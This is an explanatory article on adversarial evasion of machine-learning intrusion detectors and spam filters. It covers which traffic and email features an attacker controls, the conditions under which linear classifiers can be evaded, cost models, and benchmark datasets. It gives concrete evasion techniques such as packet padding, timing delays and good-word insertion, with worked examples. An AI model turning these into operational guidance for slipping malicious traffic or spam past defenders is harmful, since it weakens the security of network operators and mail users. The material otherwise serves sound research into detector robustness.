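# Which features attackers can control in network intrusion detection and spam filtering

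## How traffic and email become inputs to a classifier

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. A spam filter does similar work on email. Both often rely on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples of past traffic or mail and sort new cases into classes such as benign and malicious. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained classifier labels it benign.

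A classifier's inputs are measurements that other software makes of the traffic or email. Each measured property, such as the mean packet size or the presence of a certain word, is a feature. Attackers normally have no access to the measuring software, but they choose what to send and, to a degree, where to send it from. These choices determine some features more than others. For example, a sender controls how many bytes go out, but the server at the other end largely controls how many come back. Evasion is therefore feasible only if attackers can use what they control to move the input across the classifier's decision boundary, the line between what it labels malicious and what it labels benign, without spoiling the attack.

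Not every NIDS learns from examples. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes signature-based detection, which compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, from anomaly-based detection, which models normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Signature-based detection produces few false alarms but misses new attacks, while anomaly-based detection can catch new attacks but produces more false alarms. Designers adopted machine learning partly so that experts would not have to keep rewriting rules. It also introduced new weaknesses, including evasion and poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier's training examples.

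### From a command to a flow record

Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, trace how an attacker's actions reach a classifier. In their example, an attacker has gained remote access to one machine inside a network and wants to know which services the neighbouring machines run. The attacker starts a port scanner, a program that tries numbered connection points, called ports, on other machines and records which ones respond. At this stage the attacker controls the tool, the targets, and options such as the speed of the scan.

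The machine then turns the command into packets, small blocks of data with a header that carries addresses, port numbers and the protocol. The attacker controls the packets less directly than the command, because the scanner and the operating system fill in most of the header fields. Administrator rights would allow finer control, such as delaying packets or replaying hand-edited ones, but edited packets can break the protocol or carry headers that look unnatural. The target machines also send packets back, and their own software determines how many and how large.

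A router or switch captures the packets going in both directions and forwards them to the NIDS. The network's owner runs this equipment, and the attacker in the example cannot alter a packet once it has left the compromised machine. The attacker also cannot be sure what the router or switch captured, because networks lose packets and machines retransmit them.

Many detectors then summarise the packets with a flow extractor, a program that groups the packets two endpoints exchange in one conversation and writes a single record, called a flow, for each group. In Verkerken and colleagues' example, one flow covers a connection from port 45088 on the scanning machine to port 22, the usual port for the remote-login service SSH, on another machine. The client sent 321 bytes in 6 packets, and the server sent 451 bytes in 9. Forward features describe the client's packets, and backward features describe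 the server's.

Other features are calculated from these four counts. Forward packets carry a mean of 321 / 6 = 53.5 bytes, and the flow carries 772 bytes in 15 packets. An attacker who wants a larger forward mean has to send larger packets, which also raises the forward total and the flow total. The 451 bytes from the server are harder to influence, because a different request may change the reply but the attacker cannot directly set its size.

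The last step turns the record into a feature vector, the list of numbers that the classifier receives, and the defender decides what goes into it. Verkerken and colleagues deleted both network addresses, the timestamp and several other fields, because a classifier can learn such details of a test network as shortcuts instead of what attacks look like. They also replaced each port number with a code for one of three standard port ranges. An attacker who then moved from source port 45088 to 45089 would change the flow record but not the vector, and changing a field in a way the detector ignores does not help an attacker evade it.

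### From a message to a list of words

The sender of an email controls more of its initial content. The spammer writes the subject and body, and can also set the visible "From" line, the date and other headers more or less at will. Each mail server that accepts the message then adds a "Received" line, which normally records the time and the machine that handed the message over. A spammer can add false "Received" lines before sending the message, but the recipient's own server writes its line on arrival and takes the network address from the connection itself.

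The filter then extracts features from the text, the headers or both. A common method for text is the bag of words, which *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) uses in its spam example. The designer takes the words that occur in a set of training emails and keeps the most informative ones; the vocabularies in that example ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 words. Each message becomes a vector with one position per vocabulary word, holding 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. The vector does not record word order or how many times a word occurs.

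Their classifiers are linear. Training gives each word *i* a weight *wᵢ*, and the classifier computes the score

*g*(*x*) = *w₀* + *w₁x₁* + … + *wₙxₙ*

where *xᵢ* is the 0 or 1 for word *i* and *w₀* is a constant. A message with a score below zero passes as legitimate, so the decision boundary is the set of vectors with a score of exactly zero. Suppose that *w₀* is −0.5, that "prize" has weight 2, and that "meeting" has weight −1.8. A message with "prize" and no other listed word scores 1.5 and goes to the spam folder. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to −0.3 and the message gets through. This is good word insertion, the addition of words typical of legitimate mail. Its counterpart, bad word obfuscation, disguises a word such as "prize" so that the filter fails to recognise it and its 1 becomes a 0.

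A filter can also use header features, such as the connecting address in the "Received" line added by the recipient's server. Rewording the message does not change this address.

### Feature space, problem space and the contrast with images

The feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the problem space is the set of real objects those vectors represent, such as commands, packets and emails. A perturbation is a change made to an input to alter the classifier's decision. An experimenter can apply one in either space, and editing a vector takes only a line of code. A real attacker has to make changes in the problem space and accept whatever feature vector results.

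Whether editing feature vectors is a realistic way to simulate an attack depends on the domain. Biggio and colleagues simulate their spam attack this way, which is reasonable for a bag of words because changing a 0 to a 1 corresponds to adding a word to the email. For flow records, Verkerken and colleagues know of no function that maps a command to the flow it will produce, and they warn that a hand-edited flow may be one that no attacker could have caused. They recommend testing detectors with host-space perturbations, in which the attacker pursues the same goal through different actions on a machine they already control.

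Much of the research on evasion developed around image recognition, where the gap between the two spaces is barely noticeable. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* that the usual threat model for images gives the adversary full control of every pixel. Each pixel can also change independently of the others. The main limit on the attacker is a cap on the total change, which stands in for what a human viewer would notice. That cap means little for a flow record, because people don't view it as an image.

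Traffic is also subject to domain constraints, which are rules that every real input satisfies. Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, give the example of TCP flags, which are control bits in TCP headers. A flow that uses UDP, a different protocol, cannot have them. A vector that describes a UDP flow with TCP flags set might fool a classifier, but no traffic could produce it, and a defender could discard it for that reason alone. The link between byte counts, packet counts and means is also a domain constraint.

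A feature vector can obey the domain constraints and still be useless to an attacker. The 2020 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues separates limits on the domain from limits on the adversary, and gives round-trip time, the delay before a reply arrives, as a feature that an adversary may be unable to control. A vector with a shorter round-trip time can therefore be realistic but beyond a given attacker's reach. In one of the paper's worked examples, the algorithm relabels a flow from TFTP, a simple file-transfer service that runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP. To keep the record consistent, it switches the protocol to TCP and sets the features that do not belong to TCP to zero. The result describes a permissible flow, but an attack on a TFTP server would no longer work as an FTP session.

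Even with images, attackers do not always control the pixels. Verkerken and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to mislead a self-driving car usually cannot edit the pixels its camera records and has to tamper with the road sign instead. Attackers fully control the pixels only in digital images they supply themselves. Phishing pages come close to that case when a detector examines the logo, because the attacker owns the page and can alter the logo's pixels before anyone visits.

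Researchers disagree about how much protection the constraints give. Ennaji and colleagues regard evasion as a fundamental threat to NIDS because attackers have considerable flexibility in shaping their traffic. Of the two Sheatsley papers, which share several authors, the 2020 paper concludes that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust, while the 2021 paper concludes that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images.

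### Measuring detection

The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags by mistake. An evasion attack lowers the true positive rate but does not change a fixed detector's false positive rate, because the attacker changes only malicious inputs. The defender can often recover some lost detections by setting the detector to flag inputs more readily, but it will then flag more benign inputs too.

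Small false positive rates matter because benign inputs are so numerous. On the home network that Verkerken and colleagues studied, one capture of ordinary traffic yielded nearly 50,000 flows, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 50 false alarms. For email, Biggio and colleagues consider losing a legitimate message to the spam folder much more harmful than letting a spam message through, and they score filters only on their performance at false positive rates of up to 10%.

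Papers on evasion often report a success rate, which may exclude attacks the classifier missed even without perturbation. In one run of the 2020 experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues, the test data contained 6,416 attack records. The classifier labelled 2,532 of them benign before they were perturbed, so its true positive rate was about 61%. The success rate for that run covers only the remaining 3,884 records. It is a fair measure of the perturbation method, but the detector was already weak.

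### The datasets behind the evidence

Most experiments on NIDS evasion reuse a few public datasets. The oldest still in wide use is NSL-KDD. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues assembled it from selected records of a 1999 competition dataset in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*. According to the dataset's description on the machine-learning data repository OpenML, MIT Lincoln Labs recorded nine weeks of the underlying traffic on a simulated local network for a 1998 evaluation programme of DARPA, the US military research agency.

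Each NSL-KDD record describes one connection with 41 features, which IEEE's reference entry *nsl kdd* sorts into three groups. Basic attributes include the connection's duration and byte counts. Content features record events found in the packet data, such as failed logins. Traffic features summarise recent activity, either the past two seconds or the previous hundred connections to the same host or service. Some features are categories, and Sheatsley and colleagues expand these into separate yes-or-no inputs, which gives their classifier 123 inputs in total.

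The simulation left artifacts in the original DARPA data. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *kdd cup 1999*, attack traffic was often easy to identify by its TTL alone, a packet-header counter that drops by one at each router. The competition version fixed some of these faults but introduced others, including many duplicate records, which NSL-KDD was meant to correct.

The Australian Centre for Cyber Security created UNSW-NB15 in 2015 as an update to earlier datasets. It used a commercial traffic generator to produce normal traffic and nine types of attack, then extracted 48 features. The CIC-IDS datasets from 2017 and 2018 consist of flow records, but their first releases contained errors in feature extraction and labelling. Other researchers published corrections in 2021 and 2022, and Verkerken and colleagues use only the corrected versions.

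All four network datasets come largely from laboratories, and the newest is eight years old. Later researchers cannot run a different command on those networks, so they edit the stored records instead. Verkerken and colleagues examined 201 papers on attacks against learning-based NIDS by hand and found that only 12 collected original traffic from a real network.

The main mail corpus, TREC 2007, is also old, but its mail is real. It comes from the spam track of the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of public evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) lists 75,419 messages, 50,199 of them spam. These are all the messages that reached one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007. In the evaluation, filters received the messages in chronological order, and NIST's *Proceedings* for that year state that the organisers compared each verdict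 with a human-checked label.

The 2007 corpus keeps its original delivery headers because all its messages were delivered to a single server. In the 2006 English corpus, much of the spam came from a separate collection. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) reports that the organisers altered the added spam to match the legitimate mail in recipient, server and delivery time. Otherwise, a filter could have told the two classes apart by their source.

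## When partial control of the features is enough for evasion

An attacker can evade a classifier without controlling every feature. Let *x* be the feature vector of the original attack, *δ* a vector of changes to its features, and Ω the set of such vectors the attacker can produce. The attacker then does a constrained search for a *δ* in Ω such that the classifier labels *x* + *δ* benign.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat the search as a minimisation in which the attacker picks the change in Ω that gives the lowest malicious score. The attack succeeds if that score is below the decision threshold. Attackers who do not know the exact threshold can require a score some distance below it, which makes the search harder.

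*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) adds constraints beyond the cap on total change used for images in domains such as botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked machines. Some features cannot be changed, some accept only certain types of value (a packet count must be a whole number), and some are mathematically related to others. Biggio and colleagues also require that the malicious input keep its function.

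These constraints limit which features an attacker can change, how far, and in which direction. An attacker may be able to pad packets with extra bytes but unable to shrink them below the size of the data the attack has to carry. If the detector treats large packets as suspicious, padding them does not help the attacker evade it.

Links between features, such as those between the byte counts and means in a flow record, also limit the attacker. Finally, the attack still has to work. An attacker can slow a flood of requests to a trickle, but the requests then no longer overload the server.

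### The condition for a linear score

For a linear score, such as that of the bag-of-words spam filter, the search can have an exact answer. Changing *x* to *x* + *δ* changes the score to

*g*(*x* + *δ*) = *g*(*x*) + *w₁δ₁* + … + *wₙδₙ*

Suppose that each feature has its own permitted range and that moving one feature does not affect the others. Each term then depends on a single change, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. To do this, the attacker moves each feature *i* as far as its range allows, down if *wᵢ* is positive and up if *wᵢ* is negative. The largest reduction available from that feature, *rᵢ*, is the size of the move multiplied by the size of the weight. A feature that cannot move, or that can move only in the direction that raises the score, has *rᵢ* = 0.

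The lowest score within reach is therefore *g*(*x*) − (*r₁* + … + *rₙ*). If the classifier flags every score above zero, evasion is feasible exactly when

*r₁* + … + *rₙ* ≥ *g*(*x*)

In words, the largest reduction available from the controllable features has to cover the input's margin above the threshold.

For example, a detector might have three features and a constant of −1.4. The third feature is a score for the location a connection comes from, and at first the attacker cannot change it.

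| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution to score | Largest permitted cut | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Location score | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The original score is 1.2 + 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 1.5. The attacker can remove at most 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. That leaves a score of 0.4, so the detector still flags the connection. If the attacker can also bring the location score to 0, the total reduction rises to 2.3, the score falls to −0.8, and the connection passes.

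The location score would not trigger an alert by itself, because with the first two features at zero the total score would be 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. Evasion fails in the first case because the other two features still contribute 0.6 at their lowest permitted values, and the most they can contribute without triggering an alert is 0.2. If the attacker could cut the first feature by 1.5 instead of 1.0, the total reduction would be exactly 1.5 and the connection would pass from its original location. A feature the attacker cannot change therefore protects this detector only if the attacker's changes to the other features are also limited.

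Links between features change how much an attacker can reduce the score. Suppose that the attacker cannot lower the second feature, and that it rises by half of any cut in the first. Cutting the first by 1.0 still removes 0.8 from the score, but the second rises by 0.5 and adds back 0.25. The net reduction is 0.55, half of what an experimenter would calculate by treating the two features as independent. If the attacker also controlled the location score, the total reduction would be 0.55 + 1.2 = 1.75, which is still enough for evasion, but the final score would be −0.25 instead of −0.8. If the second feature rose by more than 1.6 for each unit cut from the first, cutting the first would raise the score.

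When the links between features are linear, like this one, an attacker can still find the best combination exactly by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear limits. Other links are harder to handle, such as a mean packet size, which is one feature divided by another. The classifier may also be nonlinear. In a decision tree or a neural network, the effect of changing one feature can depend on the values of the others, so the attacker can't add up a fixed reduction for each feature and has to search instead. The search may miss an evasion that exists.

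The margin also depends on the defender, who chooses the threshold. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked this out for naive Bayes, a spam classifier that compares how often each feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and multiplies the resulting ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the linear condition applies. They derived the threshold from the value of each possible outcome, with 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a missed spam message and a larger penalty for losing a legitimate one. A penalty of 10 means the filter flags a message only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. A penalty of 1,000 raises the required odds to 500.5 to 1. In natural logarithms, this increase lowers the margin of every flagged spam message by about 4.5, so protecting legitimate mail more carefully also makes evasion easier.

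### Putting a price on each change

Treating each feature as either changeable or fixed is often too crude. A spammer can delete the product's name from a message, but the message will then sell less. Dalvi and colleagues specified how much the attacker loses by each change of a feature from one value to another. Their attacker looks for the set of changes with the smallest total loss that lowers the classifier's score enough to evade detection, and makes those changes only if the loss is less than the gain from getting the message through.

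Finding the lowest-cost set of changes is difficult when each change is all or nothing, as adding a word is. The task then includes the knapsack problem, which involves choosing indivisible items of different sizes and values, and for which no fast exact method is known. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rounding the logarithms, which gives an answer as precise as the attacker wants. They also found a quick test for messages that are not worth disguising. No attack is worthwhile unless some single change removes at least as much score per unit of cost as the margin divided by the attacker's payoff. With a margin of 10 and a payoff of 20, for example, some change has to remove at least 0.5 per unit.

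Dalvi and colleagues tried three cost models against naive Bayes on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages. The spammer's payoff was 20 units in each model. In the first, the spammer could only add words, at one unit each. In the second, the spammer could also only add words, but the cost depended on their length, and the payoff covered 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, at one unit each. With a penalty of 10 for losing a legitimate message, the filter missed 94 spam messages before any changes. It missed all 481 under the first model, 477 under the second, and 408 under the third. Almost every message got through in the first two models even though the spammer could not remove any suspicious words. However, the spammer knew the filter completely, and the filter did not adapt. Dalvi and colleagues also built a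 filter that anticipates the changes.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used costs to measure how hard a classifier is to evade. They start from the input the attacker would most like to use, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and charge for every departure from it. If *b* is that ideal input and *cᵢ* is the price of moving feature *i* by one unit, the cost of using *x* instead is

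cost(*x*) = *c₁*|*x₁* − *b₁*| + … + *cₙ*|*xₙ* − *bₙ*|

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of this sum over all inputs that the classifier labels benign. Lowd and Meek expect the product's name to have a higher weight in the sum than most words in the message.

The worked example can use prices instead of a ban on changing location. In this variant of the version without links, the three features cost 1, 2 and 10 per unit to change, and the location score can change by fractions of a unit. The first feature gives the most reduction for the money, so the attacker cuts it by the full 1.0 at a cost of 1. The attacker then cuts the second by 0.6, which costs 1.2. Removing the remaining 0.4 of the margin takes a cut of one third in the location score, which costs 3.33. The minimal adversarial cost is about 5.5, so an attacker goes ahead if the expected gain is 6 but not if it is 5.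 If location costs 1,000 per unit, the total is about 335.5. The cost of evasion grows without limit as the price of changing location does, so an out-of-reach feature is the limiting case of an infinite price. Dalvi and colleagues assign an infinite cost to impossible changes in one version of their model.

Lowd and Meek also proved that, when features are continuous and unbounded, an attacker can evade a linear classifier with the least effort by changing only one feature, the one with the greatest weight relative to the effort of changing it. In the example this is the first feature, and removing the whole margin would take a cut of 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.875. The feature's value is only 1.5, so the cut would make it negative, which is impossible for a byte count or a duration. Limits on how far features can move force the attacker to change several of them.

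Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the one-feature result to any classifier whose flagged region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two flagged points never leaves the region. Suppose an attacker evades such a classifier by changing several features by a total of *C*. The new input lies between the points the attacker would reach by changing just one of those features by *C*. If the classifier flagged all of these points, it would also flag everything between them, including the new input. At least one of the single-feature changes must therefore evade the classifier too. An attacker with *D* features to choose from has only 2*D* such points to test for each value of *C*, one up and one down for each feature.

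Nelson and colleagues use the same weighted distance as Lowd and Meek, in which every feature has a positive and finite weight for how much changing it hurts the attacker. Removing the link from a spam message is their example of a change that hurts the attacker a lot. Their method assumes that the attacker can test any feature vector, which they acknowledge is generally difficult for a real attacker.

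In practice, whether partial control is enough depends on how many useful features the attacker can change. Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, using almost 290,000 yes-or-no features extracted from them. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which fits the weights differently. The simulated attacker could only add or disguise words from a fixed list, with each word counted as one change, and learned about the filter by sending test messages.

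An attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words, about 8% of the features, needed a median of 23 changes to evade naive Bayes and 10 to evade maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 34 and 12, and with 1,000 random words they were 31 and 12. Against the maximum-entropy filter, then, having 1,000 words instead of 23,000 meant only about two extra changes. Lowd and Meek attribute that filter's weakness to its having more features with large weights, since changing any one of them lowers the score a lot.

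These figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it was. They exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the verdict, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Some messages also needed far more changes to disguise, up to 761 against naive Bayes. With the dictionary list, the attacker sent a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes, although the shorter lists needed about a tenth as many. However, the filters were stricter than most users would accept, since Lowd and Meek set them to flag 10% of legitimate mail.

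Defenders who want to use such models have to estimate the attacker's costs. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) criticise Dalvi and colleagues for assuming that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, which they consider unrealistic in security. They treat the attacker's gains and costs as uncertain. The defender draws many possible sets of values, works out the best attack for each, and takes the probability of a given change to be the share of draws in which it is best. A defender who is unsure whether changing a feature is too costly for attackers can then assign the change a wide range of costs instead of treating the feature as fixed.

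### From feature vectors back to real attacks

The calculations so far take place in feature space, but the attacker has to act in the problem space. Pierazzi and colleagues describe in general how the two relate. They write *φ* for feature extraction and *z* for the real object, so the object's feature vector is *x* = *φ*(*z*). The attacker applies a series of transformations *T* to the object, and the classifier receives *φ*(*T*(*z*)). In most domains *φ* has no inverse, because several objects may share a vector and some vectors match no object.

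An attack in the problem space has to meet four conditions. It can use only the transformations available to the attacker, who may be able to add material but not remove it. The transformed object must preserve the semantics of the original, meaning that it still does what the attacker needs. Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests the object has to pass. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, it must survive preprocessing, which is any clean-up the defender performs before classification. For example, hiding legitimate words in invisible text does not help a spammer if the filter strips invisible text first.

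These conditions determine Ω, the set of permitted changes in feature space, but Ω may not capture all of them. As a result, an attacker who aims for *x* + *δ* often ends up with

*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

where *η* stands for side-effect features, the additional feature changes that come from satisfying the conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues illustrate this with software. To imitate a benign program, an attacker may add a call to a particular system function. The call needs valid parameters and supporting code, and these may register as features too. In the worked example, the rise of 0.5 in the second feature was a side effect of cutting the first by 1.0. That one was easy to predict, but in general the attacker cannot calculate side effects in advance, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

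Side effects can raise or lower the score. If *δ* already gives the lowest score that Ω permits, side effects can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If *δ* moves the input just across the boundary, they may move it further into the benign region or back out. An attacker who expects side effects therefore has a reason to aim well past the boundary.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when a real attack exists. The first is that a real attack exists only if an attack in feature space also succeeds under Ω. A calculation like the one in which 1.1 fell short of 1.5 can therefore rule out a real attack, provided that Ω includes everything the attacker can do. In network traffic, for example, if an experimenter treats the size of a server's reply as fixed, but the attacker could change it by making a different request, the simulated attack's failure doesn't show that the detector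 is safe. If Ω instead permits too much, the simulation produces evasions that no attacker could carry out.

The second theorem guarantees a real attack if a successful attack exists in feature space and, for every change in Ω, the attacker knows a valid transformation that produces exactly that change. Attackers who supply their own digital images nearly meet this condition. It is stronger than evasion requires, because the attacker needs to produce only one evading vector.

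Pierazzi and colleagues note in a corollary that attackers who exactly control only some features can limit their search for an evasive input to those features. Adding a word to an email comes close to giving this control under a bag-of-words filter, but padding a packet does not, because flow features are linked.

Attackers who lack exact control of the features can search in two ways. They can make random changes to the object, see how the classifier responds, and build on the changes that help. Or they can work out which feature changes would lower the score most and look for transformations that roughly produce them. Both take effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how long different attacks took to generate one example. For botnet traffic, an unconstrained attack took 0.12 seconds and one that respected the constraints took 0.95 seconds. For malware, an unconstrained attack on the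 feature vector took 0.002 seconds, while one that modified real program files took 45.3 seconds. They attribute researchers' preference for unconstrained feature-space attacks to the difficulty of building realistic ones.

A realistic attack can succeed even when the attacker controls only some of the features. Pierazzi and colleagues tested one on Android malware, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps. Their attacker knew the classifier completely but could only add code to malicious apps, taking it from benign ones. The target was DREBIN, a linear classifier that records whether an app contains components such as permissions and web addresses. Because the attacker never removed anything, only added features with negative weights could lower the score. The attack evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, and each app took minutes to produce.

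## Which network traffic features a sender can change

The attack on DREBIN could add code to an app but not remove any. Similarly, senders of network traffic can easily add bytes, packets or waiting time, but they can remove only a limited amount, because an attack has to carry a minimum of data and wait for certain replies.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, call a feature perturb-able if an attacker can change it by altering the traffic, without defeating the attack or breaking the network's rules. A feature can fail this test even though the attacker is able to change it. Anyone can send packets to a different destination address, for example, but the packets then miss their target.

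The table below sorts common flow features by how a sender can change them. It assumes the attacker runs the client but not the server.

| Features | How the sender can move them | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Client packet sizes and byte totals | Pad packets, or split data across more of them | The receiving program has to accept the result |
| Gaps between client packets, flow duration | Wait before sending | A slow attack may time out or lose its effect |
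| Client packet counts | Send extra, repeated or smaller packets | Extra packets must not disrupt the session |
| Means and standard deviations | Change many packets a little or a few by a lot | One packet matters less as the flow gets longer |
| Totals and rates for the whole flow | Any of the methods above | The server contributes part of the value |
| Server packet sizes, counts and gaps | Send different requests, or respond late | The server decides what it sends |
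| Counts over many flows | Open connections more slowly, or to other targets | Other users' connections affect the count |
| Protocol, destination port and address | Direct the traffic elsewhere | The attack no longer reaches its target |

### Packet sizes

A sender can enlarge a packet by padding it with extra bytes. In the flow from the scanning example, the client sent 321 bytes in 6 packets and the server sent 451 bytes in 9. Padding one client packet with 100 bytes would raise the forward total to 421 bytes and the forward mean from 53.5 to 70.2 bytes per packet. The flow's total would rise from 772 to 872 bytes, and the padded packet might also raise the maximum packet size.

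Some packet-size features are easier to change than others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) gives the example of maximum packet size, which a sender can raise by enlarging a single packet. To raise the minimum, the sender has to pad every packet smaller than the new minimum. The sender can lower the minimum with one small packet, but has to split every large packet to lower the maximum.

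Padding one packet raises the mean packet size less in a longer flow. Adding *b* bytes to one of *n* packets raises the mean by *b*/*n*, so 100 bytes add 16.7 bytes to the mean of 6 packets but only 0.17 to the mean of 600. Raising the longer flow's mean by 16.7 bytes takes 10,000 bytes of padding, which is more than one ordinary packet can hold, so the sender has to pad many packets.

The padding must also be large enough to matter after preprocessing. Many detectors divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. If the standard deviation of the maximum packet size is 500 bytes, increasing the maximum by 100 bytes changes the classifier's input by only 0.2.

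Padded packets must also be valid. In an attack that elShehaby and Matrawy reproduced, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added a few random bytes to each chosen packet. They kept the packet within its maximum length and recalculated its checksum, a number that receivers use to detect damaged packets. Network software then accepts the packet, but the program that reads the data may still reject the unexpected bytes.

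### Gaps, duration and rates

A sender can lengthen the gap between two packets, called the inter-arrival time, by waiting. Suppose the client in the example sent its six packets 0.4 seconds apart, and these included the first and last packets of the flow, so the exchange lasted 2 seconds. If the client had waited an extra 3 seconds before sending its last packet, the features would have changed as follows.

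| Feature | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between client packets | 0.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Mean gap between client packets | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Standard deviation of these gaps | 0 s | 1.2 s |
| Flow duration | 2 s | 5 s |
| Packets per second, both directions | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Bytes per second, both directions | 386 | 154.4 |

The client could instead spread the 3 seconds evenly over the five gaps, making each 1 second long. The longest gap would be 1 second and the standard deviation would stay at zero, but the mean gap, duration and rates would change exactly as in the table. The sender can therefore choose some of the features a delay affects, but cannot slow the flow without lowering its rates. To keep the byte rate at 386 with a duration of 5 seconds, the two sides would have to exchange 1,930 bytes instead of 772.

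elShehaby and Matrawy describe the same chain. An attacker who raises the longest forward gap may also change the flow's duration, its packet rate, and the total and mean of the forward gaps. They call the unintended changes "collateral damage features", which are the side-effect features of Pierazzi and colleagues under another name. A detector that treats long gaps as benign may treat long durations as suspicious, in which case the delay helps and hurts at once.

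Shortening the gaps between packets is harder than lengthening them. The network and the sender's machine limit how quickly packets can leave, so an attacker already sending at full speed can only slow down. A client also often needs the server's reply before it can send its next message.

Delays can also make an attack fail, such as when a login session times out. elShehaby and Matrawy give the example of a denial-of-service attack with large delays, whose traffic is still valid but no longer overwhelms the target. A slow scan, however, still finds open ports.

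A sender can partly control round-trip time, which Sheatsley and colleagues gave as a feature an adversary may be unable to control. UNSW-NB15 records the time a TCP connection takes to set up as the sum of two waits. The first, from the client's opening packet to the server's answer, depends on the server and the network, and the client cannot make the server answer faster. The second lasts from that answer to the client's acknowledgement, so the client can lengthen the total by sending the acknowledgement late.

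### Packet counts

A sender can raise the forward packet count by splitting data across more packets, repeating requests or sending dummy packets. Splitting leaves the amount of data unchanged, so the mean packet size falls. If the client in the example had sent its 321 bytes in 12 packets, the mean forward packet size would have been about 26.8 bytes, not counting extra headers.

Over TCP, the server acknowledges the data it receives, so extra client packets tend to produce extra server packets. Repeating a request can produce even more, because the server may answer each copy in full. Dummy packets must not disrupt the session. If the server reads their contents as part of a password or command, that step of the attack may fail.

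The client can only lower the packet count by packing the same data into fewer, larger packets or by leaving some data out. Neither method can remove the packets that TCP needs to open a connection.

### The server's packets

The client cannot edit the server's replies, but it can influence some of them. Requesting a longer web page brings back more bytes in more packets. Pausing mid-session delays the server's next reply, which lengthens the gap between backward packets. A TCP client can also make the server send less at a time by announcing that it is ready to receive only a small amount of data.

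An attacker's influence over the server's responses is imprecise, because the attacker usually does not know exactly how the server will respond. It may also be useless for the main step of the attack. For example, a client that guesses passwords can download a long page, but this does not change the server's reply to a wrong password. Doing both in one connection changes the flow's totals, but this is possible only if the service offers both the page and the password login.

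Totals and rates for the whole flow combine both sides' packets. In the experiments of *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), the attacker can change 42 flow features, including the counts, sizes and timing of forward packets, the flow's duration, and size and rate features for the whole flow. Backward features remain fixed, as do protocol fields, TCP flags and the initial window sizes, which are the amounts of data each side first offers to receive. According to the paper, it is plausible that an attacker could roughly double a typical feature by controlling packet sizes and sending speed.

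Some of these features are harder to double than others. In the scanning example, the client could double the forward total by sending another 321 bytes. To double the total for the whole flow while the server's 451 bytes stayed fixed, the client would have to send 1,093 bytes in all, about 3.4 times as many as before.

The division between forward and backward features also assumes that the attacker runs only one end of the connection. When malware on a hijacked machine contacts a server the attacker runs, the attacker can pad or delay the replies as well, so backward features are as easy to change as forward ones.

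### Protocols, ports and flags

A server program listens for a particular protocol on a particular port, so a client that switches from TCP to UDP, or from port 22 to port 23, will normally reach a different program or none. An attacker targeting one service therefore cannot change the destination port. Malware that contacts the attacker's own server can use a different port, because the attacker can configure both ends. The sender can usually change the source port, since the client's machine picks an arbitrary number for each connection.

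Destination addresses are fixed for the same reason as destination ports, and source addresses are hard to change because the sender needs to receive the server's replies.

A sender can change some TCP flags more freely than others. Flags such as PSH, which marks data the receiver should pass on promptly, have little effect on the connection, so a sender can set them more or less often. Other flags control the connection itself. For example, a packet with a valid RST flag ends the connection immediately, so an attacker cannot freely add such packets in the middle of a session.

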